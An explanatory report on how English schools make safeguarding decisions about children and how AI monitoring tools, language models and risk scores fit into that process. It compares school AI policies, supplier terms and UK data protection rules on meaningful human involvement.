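# Keeping human judgement in school safeguarding decisions when AI tools are in use

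## How a school decides that a child may be at risk, and where AI tools come in

Safeguarding means protecting children from abuse, neglect and other harm, and acting early when they need help. In an English school, the designated safeguarding lead (DSL), a senior member of staff, has lead responsibility for it. Software now flags worrying things that pupils type on school laptops, summarises case notes and, in some child protection agencies, produces risk scores. Some schools have responded with a rule that no AI system may decide whether a child is at risk or what should happen next. That rule does not settle who decides what to do when software flags, summarises or scores a concern about a child, or whether that person really decides or merely approves the software's output.

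English schools take their procedure from the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (KCSIE), statutory guidance in force since 1 September 2026. Schools must have regard to it. The department uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice that schools follow unless they have good reason not to. Nearly every step between a first worry and a referral is a "should". This work may be more common than outsiders suppose, since English councils support about 400,000 children through social care on any given day, roughly one for every classroom, according to the department's *Children's social care national framework*.

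### From a first worry to a referral

Callum, an invented pupil, is twelve. His geography teacher notices that he has fallen asleep in two lessons in one week and is wearing the same unwashed shirt. When she asks if he is all right, he says that his mum isn't getting up much and that he has been making his little sister's breakfast. None of this proves that he is at risk. His mother may have flu, and he may be tired from staying up late on a new games console.

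The teacher does not have to settle which it is. Under KCSIE she should act immediately, follow the school's child protection policy and speak to the DSL or a deputy. She should never promise Callum that she will tell no one. She also writes down what she saw and heard, in most schools on an electronic system. The Department for Education wants these records to be clear and factual, and to separate observed concerns, professional opinion and historic information. Someone who reads the file a year later needs to be able to tell an observation, such as "asleep in period three on Tuesday", from an opinion, such as "probably neglected".

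The DSL then gathers context, because no member of staff has the full picture and the DSL is the most likely to come close to it. In Callum's case, she finds nine late marks since September and an old entry about his parents' separation. She rings his sister's primary school, and someone Callum trusts sits down with him and listens.

The designated safeguarding lead (DSL) then judges the concern against a threshold, the level of concern at which a given response is due. The "safeguarding partners" in each area (the council, the NHS integrated care board and the police) should publish a document setting out the local thresholds. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Threshold document continuum of help and support*, from a London borough, describes one level of need at which several agencies begin an early help assessment together. The next level covers children with complex needs, for whom social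 workers lead an assessment. The level above that covers children with acute needs, who are suffering or likely to suffer significant harm. The document defines the levels with words such as "unlikely" and "significantly" rather than figures, so two well-trained people can read the same file and place the same child at different levels.

The DSL then chooses between three responses set out in KCSIE. The school can support Callum through its own pastoral staff and monitor him, and the DSL should consider telling his mother, provided that this does not put him at more risk. The school can start a Family Help assessment, which many staff still call early help, to bring in other services before a problem grows. Or it can make a referral, which is a formal request for children's social care or the police to look into the child's situation. If a child is suffering harm or is likely to, the school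 should make the referral immediately. If the only concerns are Callum's lateness, tiredness and one remark about breakfast, a DSL might well choose Family Help. If Callum adds that he found his mother on the sofa last night and could not wake her, the DSL makes a referral the same day.

Whichever option the DSL chooses, she keeps the case under review and refers the child later if things do not improve. The Department for Education lists failing to re-assess as an example of poor practice, along with poor record keeping and failing to listen to the child. It also wants the DSL to be able to record the reasons for each decision, including a decision not to refer. Someone must therefore take responsibility for a decision to watch and wait, as for any other safeguarding decision.

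### The designated safeguarding lead

The designated safeguarding lead (DSL) normally decides whether a concern about a child needs a referral, as shown in the flowchart that Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE) gives to all staff. The DSL comes from the school's leadership team and should have the authority, time, funding and training that the job requires, with fresh training at least every two years. Deputies train to the same standard, and the DSL can delegate tasks to them but not the lead responsibility. A DSL or deputy should always be available during school hours in term time. If neither is available in exceptional circumstances, staff should not wait and can go to another senior leader or take advice from children's social care. Other staff may also make a referral themselves, with the DSL's support.

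The DSL also advises colleagues, attends meetings with the police and social workers, keeps the child protection files, sends them on when a pupil changes school, and has lead responsibility for online safety, which includes understanding the school's filtering and monitoring systems. Law (2026), in *How we can ensure standards for safeguarding*, argues that the role is not always well defined and proposes a competency framework meant to take schools beyond "tick-box assurance". This matters for any rule that reserves decisions for trained safeguarding staff, because such a rule depends on their training having prepared them to make those decisions.

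### What children's social care decides

Once a school refers a child, a council social worker should acknowledge the referral and decide what kind of response the child needs within one working day. If the child needs protection at once, the social worker, the police or the children's charity NSPCC takes emergency action, for instance by applying to a court for an emergency protection order. Otherwise the social worker applies two tests from the Children Act 1989, England's main child protection law. If neither test is met, the case returns to the school, which again considers pastoral support or Family Help.

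Section 17 of the Act covers help for children in need. Under the definition in Oxfordshire County Council's *Child in Need*, a child is in need if they are disabled, if they are unlikely to reach or keep a reasonable standard of health or development without council services, or if their health or development is likely to suffer significantly without those services. A child can meet this definition without anyone having done anything wrong. If Callum's mother is ill and he is running the household, he may well be a child in need, and the council's task is to work out what support the family should get.

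Under section 47 of the *Children Act 1989*, a council that has "reasonable cause to suspect" that a child in its area is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm must make whatever enquiries it considers necessary to decide whether to act. The Act defines harm as ill-treatment or the impairment of health or development. The threshold for making enquiries is low. The council needs grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the enquiries exist to find out whether the suspicion is right.

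Before the enquiries start, social workers, police, health staff and others share what they know in a strategy discussion. The Department for Education's *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026) sets out a procedure for this discussion. Social workers then lead the enquiries, with help from teachers and other professionals, according to *Child protection enquiries section 47 Children Act 1989*, from the West Yorkshire child protection procedures. The council must take reasonable steps to see the child, unless it already knows enough, and must find out what the child wants as far as is practicable. If someone refuses access, the council must apply for a court order unless it is satisfied that the child is safe without one. Citizens Advice's *Local authority investigations of child abuse* gives a limit of 45 working days for investigations under either section.

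The decision about a child like Callum consists of several decisions by different people. The teacher decides whether something is worth reporting, the DSL decides whether it warrants a referral, and the social worker decides which legal test it meets.

Other countries divide the work differently. In the United States, state laws generally require teachers to report suspected abuse or neglect themselves, often to a telephone hotline, and agency staff decide which reports to investigate. Scottish schools have a child protection coordinator, who takes concerns to social work or the police under separate legislation. Welsh schools have a designated safeguarding person, and section 47 also applies there.

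### Where the AI tools come in

Monitoring software acts at the start of this chain, sometimes before any adult has noticed anything. It runs on school devices or accounts and checks what pupils type, search for or open. It does this by matching words against a list, using a trained model to estimate what the words mean in context, or both. Filtering software is separate and blocks pages. When monitoring software finds signs of risk, it sends a monitoring alert to staff, in some products after an employee of the supplier has reviewed it. If Callum had searched on his school laptop for what to do when your mum won't wake up, the DSL might have known before the geography teacher did. The Department for Education expects every school to have appropriate filtering and monitoring, so some form of monitoring software is already part of ordinary school life, with or without AI.

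The second kind of tool is a language model that staff bring in themselves. Language models are AI systems that interpret and produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude. A teacher can use one to tidy up a note. A DSL can use one to condense four years of entries into a page, to draft the referral form, or to ask whether the facts meet the local threshold. Staff can do all of this in the same chat window, but asking about the threshold is much closer to the decision than tidying up a note.

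Pupils use chatbots too, for homework, company or advice about their feelings. A child may tell a chatbot something he has told no adult. A teacher who heard it would have to pass it on, but whether a chatbot does so depends on how its developer built it and, if the school provides it, on how the school set it up. If what the child said never reaches a member of staff, it cannot start the school's safeguarding process.

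Risk scores are used after the referral. A risk score is a number that software computes from records, such as earlier referrals or contacts with other public services, to estimate the likelihood of a later event, such as a child's removal from home within a set period. Some agencies in the United States show scores to the staff who decide which hotline reports to investigate. The school never sees the score, and the family may not either. In England, the equivalent point would be the social worker's decision, which is made within one working day and often with little information.

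### Selecting, describing, recommending and deciding

To understand how much of the judgement a tool takes over, it is more useful to ask what the tool does with a concern than which product the school has bought.

A tool selects when it determines which pupils, messages or cases staff see, and in what order. Monitoring software does this when it puts one search at the top of the DSL's queue and leaves another out. A tool describes when it gives staff an account of a case, as a language model does when it summarises Callum's file. It recommends when it proposes a response, either in words, such as "refer to children's social care", or through a score with a threshold above which staff are supposed to investigate. It decides when its output takes effect without a person's judgement in between, for instance if software automatically closes an alert or sends a referral.

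A rule against AI decisions plainly covers the last of these, but the earlier functions can also settle a case. If the software never shows the DSL Callum's search, the effect is the same as if somebody had decided it was harmless. Description can settle a case through wording. A summary might turn "Mum isn't getting up much and I do my sister's breakfast" into "pupil reports that his mother is tired", which is roughly true but omits the detail that might have carried the case over the threshold. A DSL who reads only the summary still makes the decision, but the case looks milder than it is. The risk is easier to see with a recommendation. A person who accepts every recommendation has left the deciding to the tool, even if the policy puts that person in charge.

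It can still be proper for an AI tool to select and describe material, since a designated safeguarding lead cannot read everything that a thousand pupils type, and people also leave out details when they write summaries. But the name at the bottom of the form is then weak evidence of who or what made the judgement.

### False alarms, misses and automation bias

The tool can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an alert where there was no real risk, such as when the software flags a pupil who was looking up suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* for an English essay. A miss is a real risk that produced no alert, such as when a girl describes her stepfather's violence in slang that the software does not recognise.

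In any school of ordinary size, the software will both raise false alarms and miss children at risk, and the false alarms will tend to outnumber the correct alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are at real risk. The software raises an alert for 9 of them and, wrongly, for 2 in every 100 of the other 990. The designated safeguarding lead (DSL) receives about 29 alerts, of which about 20 are false alarms. The software has also missed one child at risk, and she cannot tell this from the alerts. A more sensitive setting might find that child, but it would also produce more false alarms for her to work through.

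Three more terms describe how people respond to the tool's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, without enough checking, as when a DSL stops opening the full file because the summaries have always seemed fine. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when she refers the essay writer's family to social care because the alert was marked "high risk". An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no concern, as when a tutor notices that the girl has become withdrawn but lets it go because the monitoring dashboard shows nothing.

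A person does not have to repeat the tool's mistake. The DSL can open the essay, recognise Shakespeare and close the alert, and the tutor can report what he noticed whatever the dashboard shows. A human decision that goes against the system's recommendation is an override, and most people mean the right to override when they say that a human remains in control. But that right can go unused for years, for a good reason as easily as a bad one. When the tool is correct, a DSL who checked its advice carefully and a DSL who clicked "accept" record the same outcome. Their outcomes can differ only when the tool is wrong, and in a live safeguarding case nobody may learn of the error for months, if ever.

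## What school policies say about AI and safeguarding decisions

Schools that publish AI policies tend to write more about who makes a decision than about how carefully that person should check the AI output first. Their policies mainly cover lesson planning, homework and data protection, and the rule on decisions is often a single line. Schools are not required to have an AI policy, according to *A Safeguarding Approach to Using AI in Schools* (2026), a toolkit from LGfL, a charity that supplies schools with internet services.

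The policies compared below come mostly from English schools and from academy trusts, the charities that run many English state schools. They are examples, so they don't show how common any rule is. The table lists five rules in rough order of strictness, and each row assumes the rules above it also apply. Every row uses the case of Callum, the invented twelve-year-old whose mother isn't getting up.

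| Rule | What the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) could still do |
|---|---|
| AI supports human decisions | Let software close low-priority alerts by itself, and call that support |
| No decision without a person | Approve an AI recommendation not to refer Callum, after a quick look |
| No safeguarding data in AI tools | Describe Callum without identifying him, then ask for advice and a draft record |
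| No AI-written safeguarding records | Ask for the advice, but write the record herself |
| No AI influence on safeguarding decisions | Neither, if she takes the rule literally |

### AI supports, people decide

Greenway Primary & Nursery School's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is typical of the mildest rule. Staff use AI tools to support human decisions, not replace them, and the user always remains responsible. A checklist at the back asks staff to confirm that they are not relying on AI for decisions that need "human judgement or sensitivity". Deciding whether a child is at risk plainly needs both, but the school leaves staff to infer this.

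An academy trust's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools 2026* (2026) describes AI as "a support tool, not a decision-maker" in its section on what staff should do. The trust's compulsory rules are more demanding, because they state that staff remain responsible for outcomes and must not treat AI output as authoritative.

The Discovery School in Kent's *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) policy* refers to the 2026 edition of Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE). It allows staff to correct and overrule AI suggestions, and says that "decisions should be made by the user of AI, not the technology". This rule does not by itself reserve any decisions for trained safeguarding staff, because the user may be anyone. If Callum's geography teacher asked Copilot whether his remark about breakfast was worth reporting, and then decided that it wasn't, she would be following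 this rule even though she had broken the school's child protection procedures.

The Discovery School's three AI leads are all DSLs, and one of them is the headteacher, who signs off new tools. This means that people with safeguarding knowledge choose the software, but the same people would have to notice if they had begun to rely on it too much.

Under Archbishop Tenison's CoE High School's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, the DSL assesses concerns about harm involving AI, such as grooming or impersonation, records incidents and makes referrals where needed. This provision does not cover AI advice to the DSL about other cases, so staff have to rely on the school's general principles, which make people responsible for all decisions and put human judgement ahead of automated output. The school also bars tools that predict or profile behaviour unless it has explicitly approved them.

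Some drafting advice is weaker still. *Creating an effective school AI policy*, from the trade publication Education Business, accepts automated decisions that affect children, such as sorting them into classes, and strongly recommends telling families. It also calls human judgement essential to any outcome. A school that copied both statements into its policy would have trouble following them, because an automated decision may involve no human judgement.

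### No decision without a person

Blessed Edward Bamber Catholic Multi Academy Trust's *AI (Artificial Intelligence) Policy* (2026) forbids the use of AI to make decisions "without human intervention". Scottish Government guidance calls for human oversight when AI makes decisions that significantly affect individuals, such as grading. Neither passage mentions safeguarding, and "intervention" could mean anything from spending an hour reviewing the file to clicking once to approve the decision.

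Salutem Care and Education, which runs care and education services and works to the standards of both Welsh and English inspectorates, explicitly covers safeguarding in its *Responsible and Ethical AI Use Policy* (2025). Under the policy, AI outputs "may inform but cannot autonomously determine safeguarding actions". A qualified professional must review any AI recommendation before it influences care or education, and staff must note where AI contributed to a decision so that senior colleagues can review it. The note gives a reviewer a starting point, but it does not prove that anyone checked the advice properly.

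Salutem also lets staff use AI to summarise meetings, as long as they do not rely "solely" on the summary when the discussion concerns safeguarding. This limit is weak because a manager could comply by reading the AI summary and glancing at one page of the original notes.

*What Should Schools Include in an AI Policy?*, a blog post by the IT firm Elmdale IT, offers schools a sample principle that AI should not make "final decisions" about safeguarding and other matters. The post is a weak source, but its wording has a common gap. It does not rule out AI making earlier decisions, such as whether to report Callum's remark or close an alert about his searches.

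### No safeguarding data, no AI-written records

Staff at Blessed Edward Bamber's trust may enter personal data into an AI system if the data protection officer agrees, but they may not enter safeguarding data. Greenway Primary & Nursery School keeps all personal data out of generative AI tools.

Such rules exist to protect privacy, but they also protect the DSL's judgement. If she cannot put Callum's file into Copilot, she cannot get a summary that leaves out the breakfasts, or a recommendation based on that summary. But Greenway allows anonymised information, so a DSL could still ask, without giving names, whether a tired twelve-year-old who looks after his sister needs a referral, and the answer might influence her just as much. A ban on entering data also does little about software that already holds it, such as the school's information system or monitoring product.

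Blessed Edward Bamber's trust and John Taylor Multi Academy Trust, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), also forbid staff to use AI to write safeguarding records. The John Taylor rule extends to behaviour logs, incident reports and notes on special educational needs. Neither trust explains why records need a separate rule. One good reason is that the next person to make a decision about the child will often know only what the record contains.

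The John Taylor policy is less consistent about data. Its core principles allow AI to process safeguarding data if someone has specifically authorised it, but its section on personal data prohibits this in all cases. Staff who read only the principles could reasonably believe that an exception exists.

Blessed Edward Bamber Catholic Multi Academy Trust also tells staff not to use AI to monitor pupils, a rule that looks stricter than any above. Yet it makes ICT support staff responsible for maintaining an appropriate monitoring system, as official guidance expects. The two rules may be compatible if that system matches pupils' typing against a list of words, but if it uses a trained model, the trust is breaking its own rule. Perhaps the trust only meant that teachers should not set up their own AI surveillance, but the trust does not explain this in its policy.

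### No influence at all

The strictest wording is in the staff agreement attached to the John Taylor policy. Staff must never allow "AI content to influence safeguarding decisions". They also must not discuss safeguarding or pastoral information with AI tools, or use AI to generate any content related to a safeguarding case. Staff sign the agreement, and misuse may lead to disciplinary action.

The main part of John Taylor Multi Academy Trust's policy forbids only autonomous decisions by AI. Its risk assessment is stricter, listing tools that suggest decisions about pupils in the same row as tools that automate them, with the same control for both: "Human decision only". The trust seems to regard the suggestion itself as a hazard, even if a person reviews it afterwards.

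Salutem Care and Education takes the opposite view and lets AI output influence a safeguarding decision once a qualified person has reviewed it. Archbishop Tenison's CoE High School is closer to Salutem, because it expects staff to understand and explain decisions that AI has influenced. This disagreement matters because the John Taylor rule gives up useful help if people reliably catch bad AI advice, while Salutem's review offers less protection than it appears to if they don't.

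### How templates spread the wording

Much of this wording is borrowed from other sources. John Taylor Multi Academy Trust names its two main sources, a Derbyshire template and one from the South West Grid for Learning Trust (SWGfL), an online safety charity.

SWGfL's *School Online Safety Policy Template* (2025) tells staff to ensure that "final judgments, particularly those affecting people, are made by humans". A school's *Artificial Intelligence in schools policy* (2026) repeats the template's neighbouring sentences about fact-checking word for word. Semley CE VA School's *AI Policy* (2025) opens with the template's legal background. ICT in Schools, a firm that supports primary schools, has adapted SWGfL's material into its own template. This version of the SWGfL template uses the Welsh title "Designated Safeguarding Person", which the English school has changed to "Designated Safeguarding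 Lead".

The Derbyshire text comes from the Education Data Hub, a data protection service for schools. Archibald (2023) introduces the template in *AI Guidance for Schools* and stresses that all its wording is only a suggestion. One trust's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) copies whole sentences from it, changing "pupils" to "children". The Discovery School's line about overruling AI suggestions also appears word for word in a different trust's *AI Policy* (2026), whose section headings nearly match those of Archbishop Tenison's. All three are probably based on one template. Aspirational Futures Multi Academy Trust's *Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Our Lady Queen of Peace's *Safer Use of AI Policy* (2025) share yet another template, and their statements of intent differ only in the school's name and a few words.

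Ten schools with the same sentence in their policies may therefore not have considered the question separately. Neither SWGfL's template nor the February 2024 version of Derbyshire's has a rule specifically on safeguarding decisions, so a school that starts from either and wants one has to write its own. The John Taylor trust worked from a 2025 version of the Derbyshire text, which may have included the trust's ban on influence, but the trust also made its own additions and the ban looks like one of them.

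Other bodies have mostly left the question to schools. LGfL says its toolkit is not a template, and suggests the principle that AI should enhance human decision-making, not replace it. HIAS, Hampshire's advisory service for schools, advises schools to consider defining the safeguarding lead's role in their AI policy. The NSPCC's *AI use safety policy template* (2026), on the charity's site for sports organisations, prompts organisations to state why they use AI, how people should use it responsibly and who to go to with concerns.

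The Key's *Child protection policy* (2026) may matter more in the long run. The Key, which sells guidance to school leaders, publishes it as a model for schools to adapt, with a summary of changes for those that adapted an earlier version. A sentence about AI in such a model would reach the document DSLs work from, which a separate AI policy may never do.

### What one supplier puts in writing

Ambertrace Labs supplies Eddy AI, a platform that can alert staff to possible concerns based on wellbeing scores and patterns in behaviour or language. The *Eddy AI Safeguarding Policy* states that the product is not a "substitute for trained professionals" and that its "Warning" and "Critical" alerts are not formal safeguarding assessments. The policy leaves all responsibility for safeguarding with the school or other organisation that uses the product.

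The company is blunter about missed risks than any of the schools. It warns that "absence of an alert does not indicate absence of risk", and it does not promise that an alert will arrive on time, reach the right person or be read. It tells staff not to wait for the system to confirm a concern before acting.

The supplier wrote these terms to protect itself from legal claims, and they don't necessarily represent the whole market. The warnings are still correct, and a DSL would benefit from reading them. They also fit awkwardly with the product, because the purpose of a label such as "Critical" is to affect what staff do next. The supplier makes the DSL fully responsible for a judgement that its software is designed to influence. A school policy under which "the user" decides has much the same effect, and neither document gives the DSL more time to make the judgement.

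### The reasons that schools give

Schools explain their data rules better than their other rules on AI. Blessed Edward Bamber Catholic Multi Academy Trust warns that an insecure tool might store information outside the UK and the EU, share it with third parties, use it to train a model or expose it in a cyber attack. The trust treats protecting personal data as a safeguarding duty in itself, which is fair, since a leaked file could put a child in danger.

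The John Taylor risk assessment rates invented AI output as highly likely, and The Discovery School warns of bias relating to sex, race and disability. Archibald notes that AI can make it less clear who is accountable for a decision about a person. Archibald also mentions automation bias, but uses the term differently, to mean a gradual loss of the skill to evaluate AI output. The John Taylor trust is also concerned about lost skills and forbids staff to use AI to produce work they could not produce themselves.

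Two organisations raise objections that better software might not resolve. Salutem Care and Education says that AI lacks empathy and moral reasoning. Archbishop Tenison's CoE High School bases a similar objection on its Christian belief that every person is made in the image of God, and does not allow staff to use AI to generate pastoral responses for pupils.

The policies are much less helpful on the problems closest to a DSL's daily work. They repeatedly tell staff to check AI output but barely address the risk that a busy person may check badly. They warn about false statements from a chatbot but not about a tool that fails to flag a child at risk, leaving the supplier to point out that problem. Neither of the two strictest trusts considers the possible drawbacks of its bans, such as a DSL taking three evenings to read a file when a summary would have given them the main points in ten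 minutes. The Derbyshire template does tell schools to compare human and algorithmic accuracy if AI is to replace human intervention. That is sensible, and the same comparison would be just as useful before a school decided to ban a tool.

### Hard cases

Suppose the DSL's email program uses AI to move messages it rates as important to the top of her inbox. On a busy Friday, the geography teacher's note about Callum ends up near the bottom, and the DSL reads it on Monday. The sorting has delayed her decision by three days, but under most of these policies nobody has done anything wrong, because a person made every decision.

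The John Taylor ban probably does not cover this, because it applies to "AI content". The trust defines AI-assisted content as documents, messages and other material that AI has wholly or partly generated, which does not include the order of an inbox. Its definition of AI is wider and includes systems that produce analysis or decisions through algorithmic processes, as the sorting does. The narrower reading is still more likely, if only because staff could not follow a ban on everything in the wider definition. As LGfL points out, AI is already part of email and school information systems, often without the school's knowledge. KCSIE's advice that staff should speak to the DSL about a concern would help Callum more here than any clause about AI.

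The John Taylor policy gives spell checkers as an everyday example of AI, and Blessed Edward Bamber's trust classes spelling and grammar tools as "assistive AI". Both trusts forbid staff to use AI to write safeguarding records. Taken literally, these rules forbid a teacher to let software correct "nieghbour" in a concern form, but no sensible headteacher would read them that way, since correcting a word is not writing a record.

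However, grammar tools can also reword sentences. If Callum said "she don't hardly get up no more" and the software suggests "she rarely gets up", a teacher who accepts the change has altered a child's account that somebody may later need in his exact words. It would be reasonable to allow corrections to the adult's own sentences and forbid any change to the child's, but neither trust makes that distinction.

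The word "influence" causes more serious trouble with alerts. If monitoring software that uses AI flags Callum's search about a mother who won't wake up, a literal reading of John Taylor Multi Academy Trust's rule would require the DSL to disregard the alert. She would also have to disregard a fake sexual image of a pupil, because it is clearly AI content, even though the trust tells staff to report such images and they have to influence what she does. The trust presumably meant AI advice about a case. It could have told staff not to ask an AI tool whether a child is at risk, and not to rely on its answer if they come across one.

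Even that wording would not cover material from outside the school. LGfL asks schools to decide what happens if a visiting social worker wants to use an AI tool while seeing a child. The school can refuse, but it cannot control how the social worker writes up the visit afterwards. The DSL may not know whether a language model drafted the report, but still has to take it into account.

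## What official guidance and the law require

John Taylor Multi Academy Trust forbids AI to influence safeguarding decisions, which goes further than official guidance or the law requires. The guidance for English schools leaves these decisions to people mainly by naming who is responsible for them. Data protection law restricts significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", but it allows a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) to take advice from software. A DSL who approves whatever the software recommends may not count as meaningfully involved.

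### Keeping Children Safe in Education on AI

Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE) deals with staff use of AI mainly by referring schools to other documents. For the 2026 edition, the Department for Education proposed two new paragraphs pointing to its policy on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) and to online training materials. In the *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026), the department says these references will help schools understand their safeguarding responsibilities when they use AI tools, but it does not present them as a limit on what AI may decide.

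The paragraphs are in part two of KCSIE, which covers the management of safeguarding. The department requires all staff to read part one in full, so Callum's geography teacher could complete her compulsory reading without seeing them.

In the consultation, 64% of respondents supported including the references and 5% did not. Respondents were less sure that the addition gave schools enough clarity and support to manage risks around ethics, data protection and safeguarding. On that question, 35% said it did, 23% said it did not, and the rest had no opinion or found the question not applicable. Among those with a view, about two in five said it did not. The department warns that coordinated and incomplete responses may have affected some of its figures. Some respondents wanted clearer safeguarding expectations in KCSIE itself, along with minimum standards and practical examples. The department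 kept the references and pointed to its separate standards for AI products.

Most of this discussion treated AI as a danger to pupils. Respondents raised fake sexual images, grooming, harmful chatbots and pupils who rely on AI too much. The department's summary of their concerns does not mention DSLs who rely too much on AI. The department had also focused on dangers to pupils when it asked, in the *Keeping children safe in education 2026 government consultation*, whether KCSIE should refer to emerging risks from AI, and gave the misuse of chatbots as its example. The law firm Wrigleys lists those emerging risks among the key changes in the final guidance.

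KCSIE still comes close to reserving the decision for a person, because the DSL should not delegate her lead responsibility. A school that let software close concerns by itself would struggle to reconcile this with the guidance. But making the DSL responsible does not settle how far she may rely on software when forming her judgement. The department also proposed adding "skills and experience" to its description of the DSL, so that schools choose someone with the practical ability to do the job as well as the status. This suggests that the DSL is expected to do more than approve a computer's answer.

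The department proposed that governing bodies ensure their filtering and monitoring systems are reviewed at least once every academic year. The review should include checks that filtering works on all internet-connected devices in all relevant locations, and the school should keep a record of these checks. Governors do not have to carry out the checks themselves. These are sensible checks on the equipment, but a school could complete them all without finding out whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts properly.

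The part of the consultation about moving child protection files between schools is also relevant to AI summaries. Respondents warned that large or unstructured records can hide the main risks, which is a fair argument for a tool that condenses them. But they also said that written records are often not enough, and that professionals who rely on them without talking to each other can miss important context. The department proposed to describe a direct conversation between the two schools' DSLs as good practice where there are significant concerns. If Callum moved to another school, even an excellent AI summary of his file would not replace that conversation.

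### The department's AI policy and standards, and Ofsted

The generative AI policy that KCSIE refers to covers the tools staff use as well as those pupils use. The department has long held that anyone who uses AI to produce a document, and their organisation, remain professionally responsible for its content. A DSL who lets Copilot draft a referral is therefore responsible for everything in it.

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards updated in January, describes the capabilities and features that AI products for education should have. Its headings include filtering, monitoring and reporting, privacy, testing, mental health and manipulation. The standards are mainly useful to suppliers and people who choose software, and they matter a good deal when a school buys a chatbot for pupils. But a product could have excellent filters and strong privacy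 protection and still give a DSL poor advice about whether Callum's circumstances meet the local threshold.

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, assesses safeguarding. It does not assess AI separately, but inspectors can consider how a school's use of it affects children. They would have grounds to criticise a school that closed a worrying case without recording why, whether or not AI was involved.

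### How the law defines an automated decision

Data protection law comes closer to a ban. The UK GDPR, the main law on how organisations use personal data, applies in all four UK nations. Its old Article 22 gave people the right, with narrow exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that "solely" meant no human was involved in the decision-making process.

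Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules apply from 5 February 2026 and do not affect earlier decisions.

The Act makes automated decisions easier to justify in general, but harder to present as human decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement in taking it. The rules therefore still apply to a school if the person overseeing the tool makes no real contribution to the decision.

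The ICO breaks the definition into three conditions in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). First, the system must make a decision about a person. The ICO reads this broadly, to include a conclusion reached through analysis that may influence what someone does. Software does not make its own decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a human, for example when a payment system rejects a type of card the business has chosen not to accept. On that reasoning, monitoring software that matches Callum's typing against a list of words probably makes no decision, but a trained model that estimates what he meant may well make one. A DSL therefore has a legal reason to ask the supplier which method its product uses.

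Second, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The ICO suggests considering the effect on someone's health, education and access to essential public services, among other things. It also says that a decision of little importance to most people may be significant for those at risk, such as children. Moving Callum's search down one place in a queue would probably not be significant if the DSL read the whole queue that day. Closing his case probably would be significant, because he could miss out on help from social care.

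Third, there must be no meaningful human involvement. The Act requires a school assessing this to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person from their data. According to the ICO, this matters because profiling is often complex, so a reviewer may find it hard to explain or challenge the result. The ICO asks for particular care when the profile uses children's information.

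If all three conditions are met, the school must tell the person about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These rights are useful to someone refused a loan, but less so to a child who does not know that software has closed his case. A DSL may also have good reasons not to tell his parents.

The law firm Hogan Lovells distinguishes human intervention, which is a remedy after a solely automated decision, from human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made. Blessed Edward Bamber Catholic Multi Academy Trust's policy forbids AI decisions "without human intervention". In the legal sense, that wording would allow software to decide first and a person to look at the case later, though the trust almost certainly meant something stricter.

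### Why safeguarding files are harder to automate

The Act is much stricter about "special category" data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion, sex life and sexual orientation. An organisation may not base a significant, solely automated decision even partly on such data unless it meets one of a few conditions. The ICO warns in *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) that the restriction applies even if the amount of sensitive data is small.

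A safeguarding file will often contain health data. For example, it might record a pupil saying that his mum wasn't getting up much. If a tool is meant to infer from this that she is ill, the school is processing health data, even if the inference is wrong and she sleeps during the day because she works nights.

Consent is a poor basis for automating the decision. It must be explicit, freely given and open to withdrawal, and it must cover all the data on which the decision is based. The file may contain sensitive information about several family members, and a parent who was harming a child could refuse consent. The condition for decisions necessary for a contract has little relevance to a state school's child protection work.

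That leaves decisions "required or authorised by law", which must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The ICO says a statute does not have to mention automated decisions to authorise them, and that a general legal power may be enough if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve the purpose. The organisation must be able to show that it is, and must also meet one of 23 public interest conditions. One of them, in the Data Protection Act 2018, concerns safeguarding children and individuals at risk.

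A school could therefore argue that the law allows software to decide on its own, but it would have to explain why that was more reasonable than asking the DSL, whom it already employs to make such decisions. The argument might have some force when the task is sorting millions of messages, but it looks very weak when the decision is whether to refer one child.

The Act also prevents organisations from relying on a "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved purpose for using personal data, when they make significant decisions solely by automated means. Safeguarding vulnerable people, including children, is one of these purposes. An independent school might be able to rely on it to share a concern about a pupil, but not to have software alone decide the case.

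### What the regulator counts as meaningful involvement

The ICO's draft guidance contains the most detailed official test of whether a person really took part in a decision. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can change the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
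- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects people to apply it to every decision they make about someone. Spot checks are not enough, because they would let some decisions through without review. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

Most DSLs would easily meet the second and third criteria. The fourth is harder to meet than it looks, because safeguarding training does not necessarily explain how a particular product works. A DSL with twenty years' experience may know how to recognise neglect but not know that the software leaves out records from before a pupil changed schools.

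Designing the system does not count as meaningful human involvement in a decision, because the designers finish long before the system makes a decision about any particular child. Entering the data does not count either if the system then makes the decision, as when a deputy copies the teacher's note into a form and lets the software choose the response.

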